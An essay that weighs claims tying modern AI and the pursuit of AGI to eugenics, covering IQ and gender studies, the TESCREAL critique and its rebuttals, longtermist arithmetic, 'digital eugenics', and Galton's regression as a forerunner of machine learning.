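Cave's suggestion about jobs holds up less well now that chatbots can draft contracts, and even at the time he allowed that lawyers' worries might be partly legitimate. His suggestion about enslavement is ingenious but gives no reason to dismiss the fear. He cites the observation that affluent white men are the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence, and suggests that they have the most to lose if something cleverer comes along, but they could still be right about the dangers.

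### Does prizing brilliance keep women out?

Cave's suggestion about diversity has the most evidence behind it. Most of that evidence comes from *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines* (2015), a study by Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues. They surveyed graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty in 30 disciplines across the United States, according to the summary in *STEM/Non-STEM Divide Structures Undergraduate Beliefs About Gender and Talent in Academia*. They asked how much success in each field depends on talent that can't be taught. The fields where people believed most strongly in such talent had the fewest women at doctoral level, and the same pattern held for African Americans. Computer science was among the fields that emphasised brilliance.

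Leslie and her colleagues proposed that many people associate raw talent with men, so women may face bias in fields that prize it or decide that these fields are not for them. This explanation has an advantage over those that treat all sciences alike, because women have reached parity in some sciences and remain scarce in some of the humanities. Philosophers, for instance, value brilliance highly, and relatively few philosophy doctorates go to women.

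Other studies have found the same correlation. Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie (2015), in *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance*, found it using the beliefs of laypeople instead of academics. *Factors Influencing High School Students’ Interest in pSTEM* found it among high school students, with a correlation of −0.598 across 21 fields. That is fairly strong, since 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which the share of women falls as belief in brilliance rises.

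It does not show what causes what. Some fields may really require more of whatever IQ tests measure. *Beliefs in “Brilliance” and Belonging Uncertainty in Male and Female STEM Students* found that beliefs that a field requires brilliance partly explained why women studying science and engineering felt less sure that they belonged. Its surveys could not show whether those beliefs were accurate. However, an earlier study at the same university had found that general intelligence explained mathematics results better among physics and mathematics students than among mechanical engineering students.

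Women may also avoid these fields because there are few women in them. *Gender representation begets gender representation* (Lourenco, Novick and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four studies with 1,680 people. In the first, participants estimated the share of women in 60 occupations, and their average guesses were close to the real figures. In later studies, participants read advertisements for imaginary jobs, some asking for "high IQ, superior reasoning skills" and others for a strong work ethic. When the researchers also told participants how many men and women worked there, women in particular preferred jobs with more women, even if the advertisement stressed brilliance.

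In the first study, participants who thought an occupation required brilliance felt less strongly that they would belong in it, and this was about as true of men as of women, at least on the combined measure of belonging. That fits poorly with the original theory and with earlier experiments, in which advertisements stressing brilliance put off women but not men.

The emphasis on brilliance probably does some harm, but changing how employers talk about talent may not attract many women while those employers have so few. None of these studies examined AI companies. They also provide no evidence that employers' attitudes descend from eugenics, since a stereotype about clever men could have the same effect whatever its origin.

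### The return of IQ

Technology leaders have recently made the link between intelligence and status much more visible. NPR's *Weaponizing IQ* (2026) describes President Trump and Silicon Valley's "tech bros" as obsessed with IQ and discusses whether anyone should still be ranking human intelligence. One guest was the historian Quinn Slobodian, whose remarks appear in Boston University's *Slobodian Discusses the Politicization of IQ on NPR* (2026). He said that people in the technology industry use IQ to rank individuals by their supposed economic usefulness, and compared it to "a credit score that gets etched into your DNA". He also said that the idea that IQ should determine who governs and who runs companies comes up constantly, and gave the example of the political writer Curtis Yarvin, who he said had suggested an IQ requirement for voting in a place like South Africa.

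Cockerell (2026), in *A hotbed of eugenics*, reports that Elon Musk says publicly that he wants "smart people" to have more children, and that investors including Peter Thiel and Sam Altman back companies working on gene editing or embryo selection. She connects this to Stanford, which became a centre of the eugenics movement in its first decades under the eugenicist David Starr Jordan.

These examples show that some rich and influential men care a great deal about intelligence, and that at least one writer would use it to decide who can vote. Nobody in this reporting has measured how common such views are among the many thousands of people who build AI, and engineers do not necessarily share the opinions of their company's owner.

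In *Of Merit, Metrics, and Myth*, a chapter of her book on data and eugenics, Chan (2025) links "cognitive elites" to what she calls "techno-eugenics" in the knowledge economy. The phrase "cognitive elite" is best known from *The Bell Curve* (1994), in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that American society was increasingly sorting people by intelligence. The link to eugenics becomes plausible when members of the elite take their position as proof of natural superiority. Doing well in tests does not by itself make an elite eugenic, since a hospital may choose surgeons by examination without thinking them naturally superior.

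In WNYC's *100 Years of 100 Things*, the columnist David Brooks says that by eighth grade, at about thirteen, children from rich American families are four grade levels ahead of poorer children. He says that by then children also know whether their school considers them smart. If he is right about the gap, the test scores that later get rich children into good universities partly reflect what their parents could afford, which is a reason to doubt those scores as proof of intelligence.

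### Worthy and unworthy minds

Williams claims that AI separates worthy from unworthy minds, and this claim does not depend on what any executive thinks about IQ. According to Quinn, Williams objects to automating thought and skill because it devalues labour "and therefore" the people who do it. For example, Williams connects the wish to automate housework with contempt for the people who have traditionally done it, mostly women and often women of colour.

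The weak step in Williams's argument is the "therefore". People may want a dishwasher because washing dishes is dull, and a cheaper way of doing a job lowers a worker's worth only in the eyes of someone who already judges people by what their work earns. Many people do judge that way, though, and a translator who can no longer pay the rent suffers whether or not anyone looks down on her. Williams makes a stronger case that replacing workers harms them than that it implies a judgment of their minds.

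AI may also reduce the prestige of the minds that IQ enthusiasts admire. In the Guardian column *Maga's sinister obsession with IQ is leading us towards an inhuman future*, Slobodian points out the irony that the political coalition most fixated on intelligence is betting the American economy on a technology that will devalue the skills it prizes. Ferry (2026) claims in *AI Killed IQ*, a magazine article that offers little evidence, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has replaced IQ with five other traits. If that is Huang's view, he has rejected IQ but still lists the qualities that make a person valuable.

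### From "useful" to "worth more"

Even if IQ tests measured intelligence perfectly, and intelligence were as useful as its greatest admirers believe, clever people would not be worth more than anyone else. A patient has good reason to want a clever surgeon, but if the surgeon and a hospital porter are in the same car crash, paramedics should first treat whoever is more badly hurt. Ranking people's worth by intelligence requires the further assumption that their lives matter in proportion to what they contribute, which no test can establish.

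Some people govern better than others, which makes the case for letting the clever rule look stronger. But governing involves choosing between people's interests as well as working out how to serve them. Although an engineer knows better than the villagers whether a dam will hold, her IQ gives her no special authority to decide whether to flood their valley.

This is also why it is not enough to show that intelligence tests are inaccurate. Carrie Buck was not feeble-minded, but Virginia would have had no right to sterilise her even if she had been. A critic who objects only to the tests' inaccuracy has no answer to someone with a more accurate test. Slobodian similarly calls the obsession with IQ a symptom of a deeper commitment to permanent inequality, and says that people should confront that commitment instead of "this silly number".

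Hardly anyone in AI says outright that intelligent people are worth more. Hawking and his co-writers claimed only that intelligence is enormously useful. Musk's wish for smart people to have more children goes further and resembles Galton's hopes for the "useful classes". Still, someone could share that wish because they expect it to lead to more inventions, and believe that every child matters equally. Yarvin's reported idea about voting is the clearest case of measuring people's worth by intelligence, because it would make political rights depend on a score.

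Many people who worry about superintelligence want humans to stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves, so they must reject the idea that greater intelligence brings a right to rule, whether or not they realize it. Cave sees the same problem for an elite that owes its standing to supposed mental superiority. It must either give way to the machines or give up the belief that superior intelligence justifies its position. Outside the AI debate, Harden thinks that genes help cause differences in educational success, but she supports policies to counter natural inequalities. The New York Review article disputes her science, but her position shows that a person can believe in inherited ability without believing that some people are worth more than others.

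### Does testing machines rank people?

Developers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that benchmarks and IQ tests have overlooked similarities. Both set standards for comparing performance on tasks that supposedly require intelligence, and somebody has to choose the tasks. A developer who tests programs on law exams and coding, but never on calming a frightened child, has made a judgement about what matters. The paper concludes that no benchmark can be free of values and that benchmark makers should consider and document their own values.

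The critics are right about the choice of tasks, but scoring a program does not by itself rank anyone. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so one person can move up only if others move down. A benchmark score is often the share of tasks that a program completes, and every program could in principle reach 100%. Cranes have lifted more than people can for centuries, without making anyone think less of people who are weak.

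Developers bring back the ranking of people when they measure people and machines on the same scale. OpenAI's definition of AGI does this by comparing machines with humans at economically valuable work. A company might also announce that its program beats 90% of candidates in a law exam. A law firm could use this information, but many of those candidates will also hear it as a judgement on themselves. BYUradio's *Does IQ Really Matter?* describes insulting someone's intelligence as a statement about their worth, and largely blames IQ testing for this.

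More specific language would avoid some of this. In *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, the philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry argues that "intelligent" has an "unearned power", because people who hear it assume that the person described is clever, sensible, inventive and wise all at once. A more precise word is nearly always available. For example, a company can tell a law firm that its program drafts wills with few errors, which gives the firm the information it needs without implying anything about the candidates.

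## The claim that the pursuit of general AI descends from eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI back to eugenics through seven overlapping movements. Parts of this lineage are well documented, while others are based on resemblance. The part that matters most for judging today's AI has the least evidence.

Torres was a longtermist for many years before turning against the movement. Gebru, who works on AI systems, became concerned when people with these beliefs came to dominate the funding of her field. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 Truthdig conversation with Torres, she said that AI had always had eugenic undertones, but that she was surprised to discover "a direct link to eugenics" while they were writing the paper. They adopted the acronym because the same people kept turning up in several movements,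 and listing every movement after each name made the paper unmanageable.

### What Gebru and Torres argue

Gebru and Torres wanted to know why AI researchers so often treat AGI as an unquestioned goal. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they studied the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reports on who had funded whom, and historical work on eugenics and transhumanism. These sources can show what influential people believed and whom they knew, but not how common the beliefs are among ordinary engineers. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't share these beliefs.

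They divide eugenics into two waves. The first wave, which declined in the 1970s, needed many generations to change a population. The second wave emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other technologies raised the hope of improving people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres treat seven movements as examples of the second wave:

- Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and perhaps to become a different, "posthuman" kind of being.
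- Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist group in 1988. They combined these hopes with a libertarian faith in free markets and limitless growth.
- Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and changes the world beyond recognition.
- Modern Cosmists, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, look forward to uploading minds to computers and re-engineering space and time.
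- Rationalists belong to a community that grew up around the website LessWrong. They try to reason better, and many of them decided that AI was the most important thing to reason about.
- Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can. They began with global poverty.
- Longtermists consider effects on the far future to be among the most important considerations in ethics.

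Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating these movements as one bundle. First, the movements share roots and many members. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later helped to found longtermism. Second, members tend to believe that AGI will either create a paradise or kill everyone. Third, Gebru and Torres find the prejudices of first-wave eugenics throughout the bundle, especially its preoccupation with IQ. Fourth, the bundle's supporters are rich and influential. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a web guide to the paper, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion when they founded OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried,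 an effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud.

They then blame the pursuit of AGI for four kinds of harm. One is that nobody can properly test a system meant to do anything, because it has no defined task to check. Engineers can, by contrast, test whether a program recognises a particular crop disease. Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems "and more", and withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

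The other harms concern resources, accountability and how companies talk about "safety". Large general systems use enormous amounts of energy, and their training data is too big for anyone to know what is in it. LAION-5B, a set of five billion images, went offline in 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. Companies also describe their programs as if they could think, which draws attention away from the people who run the companies. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. By talking about human extinction, companies can present themselves as protectors of humanity while neglecting present harms. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease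 to even matter".

These harms are serious, but eugenics isn't needed to explain them. A company could underpay Kenyan workers out of greed, and that would be just as wrong. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) want the debate to move from AGI and "longtermist abstractions" to holding developers accountable, while still taking long-term risks seriously. Their case doesn't depend on whether the pursuit of general AI descends from eugenics.

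### From Julian Huxley to DeepMind

The historical argument depends most on Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. He gave transhumanism its name in his essay *Transhumanism* (1957) and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

The essay is less eugenic than one would expect. Huxley describes transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He compares humanity to someone suddenly appointed "managing director" of evolution, and says its job is to realise human possibilities as fully as it can. He thinks most people develop only a small fraction of their potential, and wants better education, more beautiful towns and techniques for spiritual peace that anyone could learn, as people learn to dance.

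Huxley does write that "quality of people, not mere quantity" should be the aim, and he calls for a policy to stop population growth from wrecking hopes of a better world. He was about to lead the Eugenics Society, so by "quality" he may well have meant heredity, but the essay never mentions heredity or breeding. Globaia describes him as writing in 1957 that humanity could transcend itself by controlling "the mechanisms of heredity". That phrase does not appear in the essay, though it may come from elsewhere in the same book. Joining it to the idea of humanity transcending itself will make readers think that transhumanism began as an explicit breeding programme.

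The next link is between Huxley and the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s, who used his word "transhumanism" and shared his hope that humanity would take charge of its own evolution. But the web page *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism* dates transhumanism in the modern sense to Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute. Dunér, in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025), looks for continuity in how Huxley and the later transhumanists thought. Their ideas could be similar even if the later group learned little from Huxley, since people who read the same biology and science fiction may reach similar conclusions.

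In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres says the movement also has roots in nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, as well as eugenics. Nikolai Fyodorov, the founder of Russian Cosmism, wanted science to bring back everyone who had ever died, which is close to the opposite of choosing who should be born. If the movement has both roots, it could have inherited its hopes of immortality from Cosmism and its interest in IQ from eugenics.

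The link between transhumanism and early AGI research is much firmer. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and said that his aim was "transhuman AGI". He popularised the term "AGI" at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also notes. In 2010, Goertzel released *A Cosmist Manifesto*, subtitled "Practical Philosophy for the Posthuman Age", with a transhumanist press. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been active in the Extropian movement, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and Thiel eventually gave it more than $1.6 million. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel for money in 2010, at his mansion after a conference called the Singularity Summit.

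| Link | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Eugenics movement to Huxley | His presidency of the British Eugenics Society | Documented |
| Huxley to the name "transhumanism" | His 1957 essay | Documented |
| Huxley to the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s | The same word and similar ideas | Plausible |
| Transhumanism to early AGI research | Goertzel's writings, shared events, early funding | Documented |
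| Transhumanism to the present race for AGI | Founders' beliefs and early funding, with strong rival explanations | Plausible |
| Eugenic prejudice to the harms of today's AI | Similar attitudes among some prominent people | Asserted |

Gebru's institute, DAIR, says on its page about *The TESCREAL Bundle* that racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI "as a result" of its eugenic roots. Supporting that causal claim would require historical evidence that the prejudices were passed down through the movements in the acronym. Racism and ableism are also common in banks and hospitals, which don't descend from those movements, so their presence in the AGI movement isn't enough to show that they came from eugenics.

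### Other reasons to want AGI

Computer scientists wanted to build thinking machines long before the Extropy Institute existed. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field, says that AI began with human-comparable intelligence as its ultimate goal. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI research aimed at machines that could perform "the most advanced human thought activities". Researchers turned to narrower problems when the early projects failed. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that people frustrated with systems that could only do things like play chess later adopted the term AGI "to try to get back to that original goal".

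So a researcher can want AGI simply because it was the AI field's goal. Novels have also inspired some people. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both admire Iain M. Banks's Culture series, about a rich interstellar society that humans share with superintelligent machines.

Money is another motive. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but considers ideology just as important. Torres's view is most convincing for the early years. In 2010 investors had little reason to expect a quick return from DeepMind, and it helped to have some who already believed that AGI would transform the world. By 2023, when Microsoft was investing a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, investors who didn't share that belief had financial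 reasons to join in.

Some critics explain the industry's outlook without mentioning eugenics. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) attributes to AI executives the belief that technology is the best way to solve any problem. It also notes that longtermism, a concern for the far future, might lead someone either to build AGI or to oppose it.

Even if historians documented every link in the table, it would be a genetic fallacy to conclude that AGI is bad because of who first wanted it. Ferdinand Porsche designed the Volkswagen Beetle for Hitler's government, but a buyer can't use that fact to judge whether the brakes work. An idea's origins are useful mainly for suggesting which faults to check for. If AGI researchers took their concept of intelligence from people who used it to rank races, they should check whether any of that ranking remains in it.

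*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also examines the origins of the critics' ideas, tracing Gebru and Torres's language about utopia and apocalypse to twentieth-century theological arguments about Christian beliefs in a coming golden age. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

### Seven movements or one?

The best-known reply to the acronym is Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the term helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares the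 outsider to a medieval peasant hearing about American politics, who would be more struck by what Republicans and Democrats agree on than by their quarrels.

Brennan objects to Torres treating everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI but reject transhumanism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has complained that the acronym implies he is an ally of the Cosmists: "I've never in my life met a cosmist".

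Torres's definition is open to this objection. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* defines a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. A woman who gives a tenth of her salary for malaria nets and reads LessWrong would qualify, even if she finds uploading her mind absurd. She might share donors and friends with transhumanists, but that would not mean she shares their hopes. However, opponents are not the only people who use the label, since Andreessen for a while put "TESCREAList" in his own Twitter profile.

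James Hughes, a sociologist and long-time transhumanist, and the researcher Eli Sennesh go further. Their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* calls the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. They defend a left-wing futurism, which they discussed again in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Hughes had argued in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that democratic governments should make human enhancement safe and available to everyone. His work shows that transhumanists need not be libertarians or admire billionaires. That does not by itself clear them of the charge of eugenics, because the Swedish government that introduced sterilisation was also left-wing. The term "conspiracy theory" is also unfair to the documented part of the history, which consists of public writings and reported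 investments.

Definitions of AGI vary too. Globaia lists several, including OpenAI's standard of outperforming humans at economically valuable work and one by Goertzel and a colleague that gives the program "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Gebru and Torres use this disagreement to argue that nobody can test such a system. But the disagreement also counts against treating the pursuit of AGI as one project with one motive, because a company that wants to automate accounting does not need a program with feelings.

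Some later writers have stretched the claim. Gebru and Torres set out to explain the race to build AGI, but *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites them to say that the AI safety movement has eugenic roots, though many of its members want to slow that race. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some critics trace all concerns about aligning AI with human wishes back to eugenics. It argues against dividing the whole debate into two camps. The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in AI's history. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

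Brennan's essay contains very little about eugenics, which is a large gap in a reply to a paper with "eugenics" in its title. Showing that the seven movements disagree does not rule out that some of them inherited something from Galton.

### Counting people who may never exist

Many critics find longtermist arithmetic the most disturbing part of the bundle. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) contains a simple version. He supposes that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each of them lives for a century, the number of future lives is

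10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Suppose someone reduces the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. On average, this saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom concludes that this reduction is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

The numbers become much larger if future people can live as computer simulations. Torres reports in Truthdig that Bostrom has estimated the accessible universe could contain at least 10⁵⁸ simulated people. With that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁸ would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive.

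The multiplication is correct, but some of the assumptions behind it are disputed. One is that a happy person never coming into existence is a loss comparable to a death. Many people think a child's death is terrible but see no tragedy in a couple deciding not to have a child. Another is that anyone can know that an action lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ rather than raising it by the same amount.

Torres fears that such reasoning could justify neglecting or even harming people alive today. Brennan replies that Torres confuses thought experiments with how people actually behave. Philosophers routinely ask whether to lie to a murderer or save one child instead of ten embryos, but almost nobody acts on the strangest answers. Longtermists debate whether a tiny chance of saving a vast future could justify killing people, but they generally treat a "yes" as a sign that the theory is flawed. Brennan adds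 that people worried about AI do not think the danger is tiny. If AI may kill everyone within thirty years, concern for people now alive is enough reason to act.

This answers the fear of mass murder well but is weaker on priorities. In 2019 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that, when evaluating actions, one may ignore effects in the first hundred or even thousand years. They meant this as guidance for real choices, including what to fund. Brennan says large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between present and future people, so they have not abandoned the present, but they still can't spend the money for AI safety on malaria.

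*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that much of this depends on facts about AI. Many longtermists consider AI the leading threat to humanity's survival this century. If the arguments for that threat fail, helping the poor or slowing climate change becomes more attractive by comparison.

Yudkowsky has come closest to basing policy on the arithmetic. He supports an international ban on dangerous AI development, enforced if necessary by strikes on data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", because then there would still be a chance of reaching the stars. Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. That defends the threat of force, but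 few governments would tell their citizens that it was acceptable for only enough people to survive to repopulate the planet.

### Whose life counts for more?

Bostrom's calculation gives every future life the same value, but another longtermist, Nick Beckstead, thought that saving some present lives might matter more than saving others. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he reasoned that people in rich countries innovate more and are more productive, so saving them has larger effects on later generations. It therefore seemed plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important than saving a life in a poor country", other things being equal.

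Other things are seldom equal, because saving a life usually costs far less in a poor country. Beckstead was also discussing the consequences of saving people, and he did not claim that anyone was inherently superior. Even so, his argument is uncomfortably close to Galton's hopes for the "useful classes". It values a child's survival partly by what she will probably contribute, so a Kenyan child would probably rank below a Swiss child, whose country is already rich. The passage does not mention race or heredity, but a policy that followed it would favour people who already have historical advantages.

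Some of Bostrom's writing is closer to first-wave eugenics. In an early paper on threats to humanity's future, he noted that intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated in some places, and that if this continued for long enough, people might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Terman had a similar worry. Torres cites the passage as proof that eugenic ideas run through the movement. But Bostrom went on to largely dismiss the threat, saying that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow for the problem to matter before other developments overtook it.

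His 1996 email is much worse. Writing to the Extropian mailing list in his early twenties, Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Torres found the message, and Bostrom published an apology in January 2023. He repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive, but left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Torres objects that he apologised for the word without withdrawing the claim. The objection is fair, because a reader of the apology could not tell whether Bostrom still thought the claim might be true.

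Torres has collected other examples. In old messages on the same mailing list, leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and several prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, the co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a system that the movement's leaders had tested for scoring its members. People with a normal IQ of 100 lost points, and only those with an IQ above 120 could earn them. The score was meant to estimate how useful somebody would be to the movement, but an organisation devoted to doing good could have first asked what a person had done for others.

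These examples show that some influential people in the bundle thought about intelligence and race as first-wave eugenicists did. However, the examples come from a determined critic who was looking for them. Torres says such attitudes "pop up everywhere" once one searches for them, but nobody has made the same search among, say, Oxford philosophers of the 1990s who had no interest in AI. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the bundle attracted prejudiced people, spread prejudice, or was about as prejudiced as its surroundings.

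### From eugenics to "digital eugenics"

Torres has recently focused more on what AGI's supporters want than on where their ideas came from. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) uses "digital eugenics" to mean the wish to replace biological humans with digital beings, either by uploading human minds or by creating separate AIs. First-wave eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to prevail over others, whereas digital eugenicists want a new kind of being to replace the whole species.

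A few people think humanity should make way for artificial successors. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that if artificial creatures could have better lives with the same resources, people should "engineer our extinction" to make room for them. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025 on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity.

Torres's other examples are weaker. Altman signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading, but someone can want to live for ever without wanting other people to disappear. When a journalist asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for a long time before saying yes, and he also said he would prefer to keep his body. Torres concludes from these and similar cases that "pro-extinctionism" is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. The virtual reality pioneer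 Jaron Lanier does say he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out, but nobody has counted how many hold this view.

In the October 2025 Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of hiding what they really want. In their bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone and that the world must stop companies from building it. Torres says the two men oppose building it only until people know how to control it, and then hope it will create a posthuman civilisation.

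The first half of the accusation has good evidence. Readers of the book might not guess it, but a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, says that failing ever to build smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic".

Torres supports the second half by distinguishing two kinds of extinction. *Terminal* extinction means that our species dies out, while *final* extinction means that it also leaves no successors. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction. Yudkowsky has said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off". But he also said that people do not face this choice. Torres reports that qualification, then writes that Yudkowsky would make the trade "happily",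 which Yudkowsky did not say. Yudkowsky's answer is still alarming, but the question was hypothetical, and his answer is not evidence of Soares's views.

Another remark fits the comparison with eugenics better. Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have an ordinary human child once transhuman children were possible, and likened it to deliberately having "a very crippled child". The analogy treats a disabled life as one not worth choosing, then extends that judgement to every ordinary human life. Disabled readers have reason to find that judgement familiar. Yudkowsky was still asking a moral question, and he did not propose that the state should stop anyone from having children.

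Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but doubts that anyone could ever control one and calls for a permanent ban. That agreement makes it harder to dismiss all talk of extinction as a cover for business interests. The charge applies better to people who warn of extinction and build the technology anyway. *Whose Safety?* argues that many of them treat the threat of apocalypse as a reason to build it first. Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023 and founded his own AI company three months later.

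### What recent AI progress has changed

Much of this literature treats AGI as a fantasy. Gebru and Torres described earlier attempts to build it as largely unsuccessful, and Torres wrote in October 2025 that superintelligence was nowhere near. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, argues that superintelligence and space colonies are implausible promises that mainly serve the billionaires who make them.

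Results from 2026 have made these doubts about what AI can do out of date. In November the evaluator METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which reported that, on tasks with checkable answers, publicly available models succeeded about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. People can still disagree about whether such systems count as AGI, but they can no longer dismiss general-purpose AI as hype.

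Some of the critics' examples are therefore dated. Galactica's three days online are weak evidence about current models. Gebru and Torres also cite a small company that translated Ethiopian languages and lost investors who believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big models performed poorly in those languages. That evidence is from 2023 and would need updating. The suggestion that talk of dangerous AI is only a distraction is also less convincing now, because the danger is harder to dismiss when the models work.

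The objection about testing applies even if AI is capable. A system that can do more kinds of work has more ways to go wrong, and METR acknowledges in its title that measurement is getting harder. This supports Gebru and Torres's preference for systems with a defined purpose, though it does not show that general systems are impossible to test. An AI that can do a day's skilled work also does not resolve Becker's objections to living on Mars, which include radiation and toxic soil, or Torres's argument that if a computer can run two copies of an uploaded mind, neither copy can simply be the original person.

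AI's success does not refute the moral claims either. It is still wrong to pay people $1.32 an hour to read descriptions of abuse, however capable the resulting program is. AI's success also does not settle whether a possible person in the distant future should count as much as a living one, or whether a handful of founders and investors had any right to choose AGI as a goal for everybody else. That last question is more urgent now than when the critics first asked it, because they could still hope then that the project would fail.

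## From eugenic statistics to AI training data

Eugenics is easier to connect with AI's methods than with the ambition to build AGI, because the formulas are still in use. Galton and two later British eugenicists, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, developed statistical tools that machine learning students still learn in their first weeks. Critics disagree about how much of the three men's outlook was passed on with the tools.

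### Galton's tall parents

Galton wanted to know how much of a parent's talent a child inherits. He experimented with seeds, then offered prizes for family records, which gave him the heights of 930 adult children and their 205 pairs of parents. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he explained that he chose height because it is easy to measure, hardly changes in the middle decades of life and, he thought, depends little on upbringing. He multiplied each woman's height by 1.08 to make it comparable with a man's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parental" height.

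Tall parents had tall children, but the children were less exceptional than the parents. When the parents were 3 inches above average, their children were about 2 inches above it. The same held for short parents, whose children were closer to average than they were. Galton put the ratio at two-thirds and the average height at 68¼ inches, which gives

predicted height = 68.25 + ⅔ × (mid-parental height − 68.25).

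For parents at 71.25 inches, the formula predicts a son of 70.25 inches. Dividing that by 1.08 gives the prediction for a daughter, about 65 inches.

The formula multiplies out to 22.75 + ⅔ × mid-parental height. Statisticians write the general version as ŷ = b + wx and call it linear regression, after Galton's phrase "regression towards mediocrity". Here x is the known value, ŷ is the prediction, and the weight w and the constant b are estimated from past cases. A machine-learning program adjusts w and b until its errors on those cases are small. More inputs require more weights, and a large neural network has billions of them, with simple non-linear steps between one weighted sum and the next.

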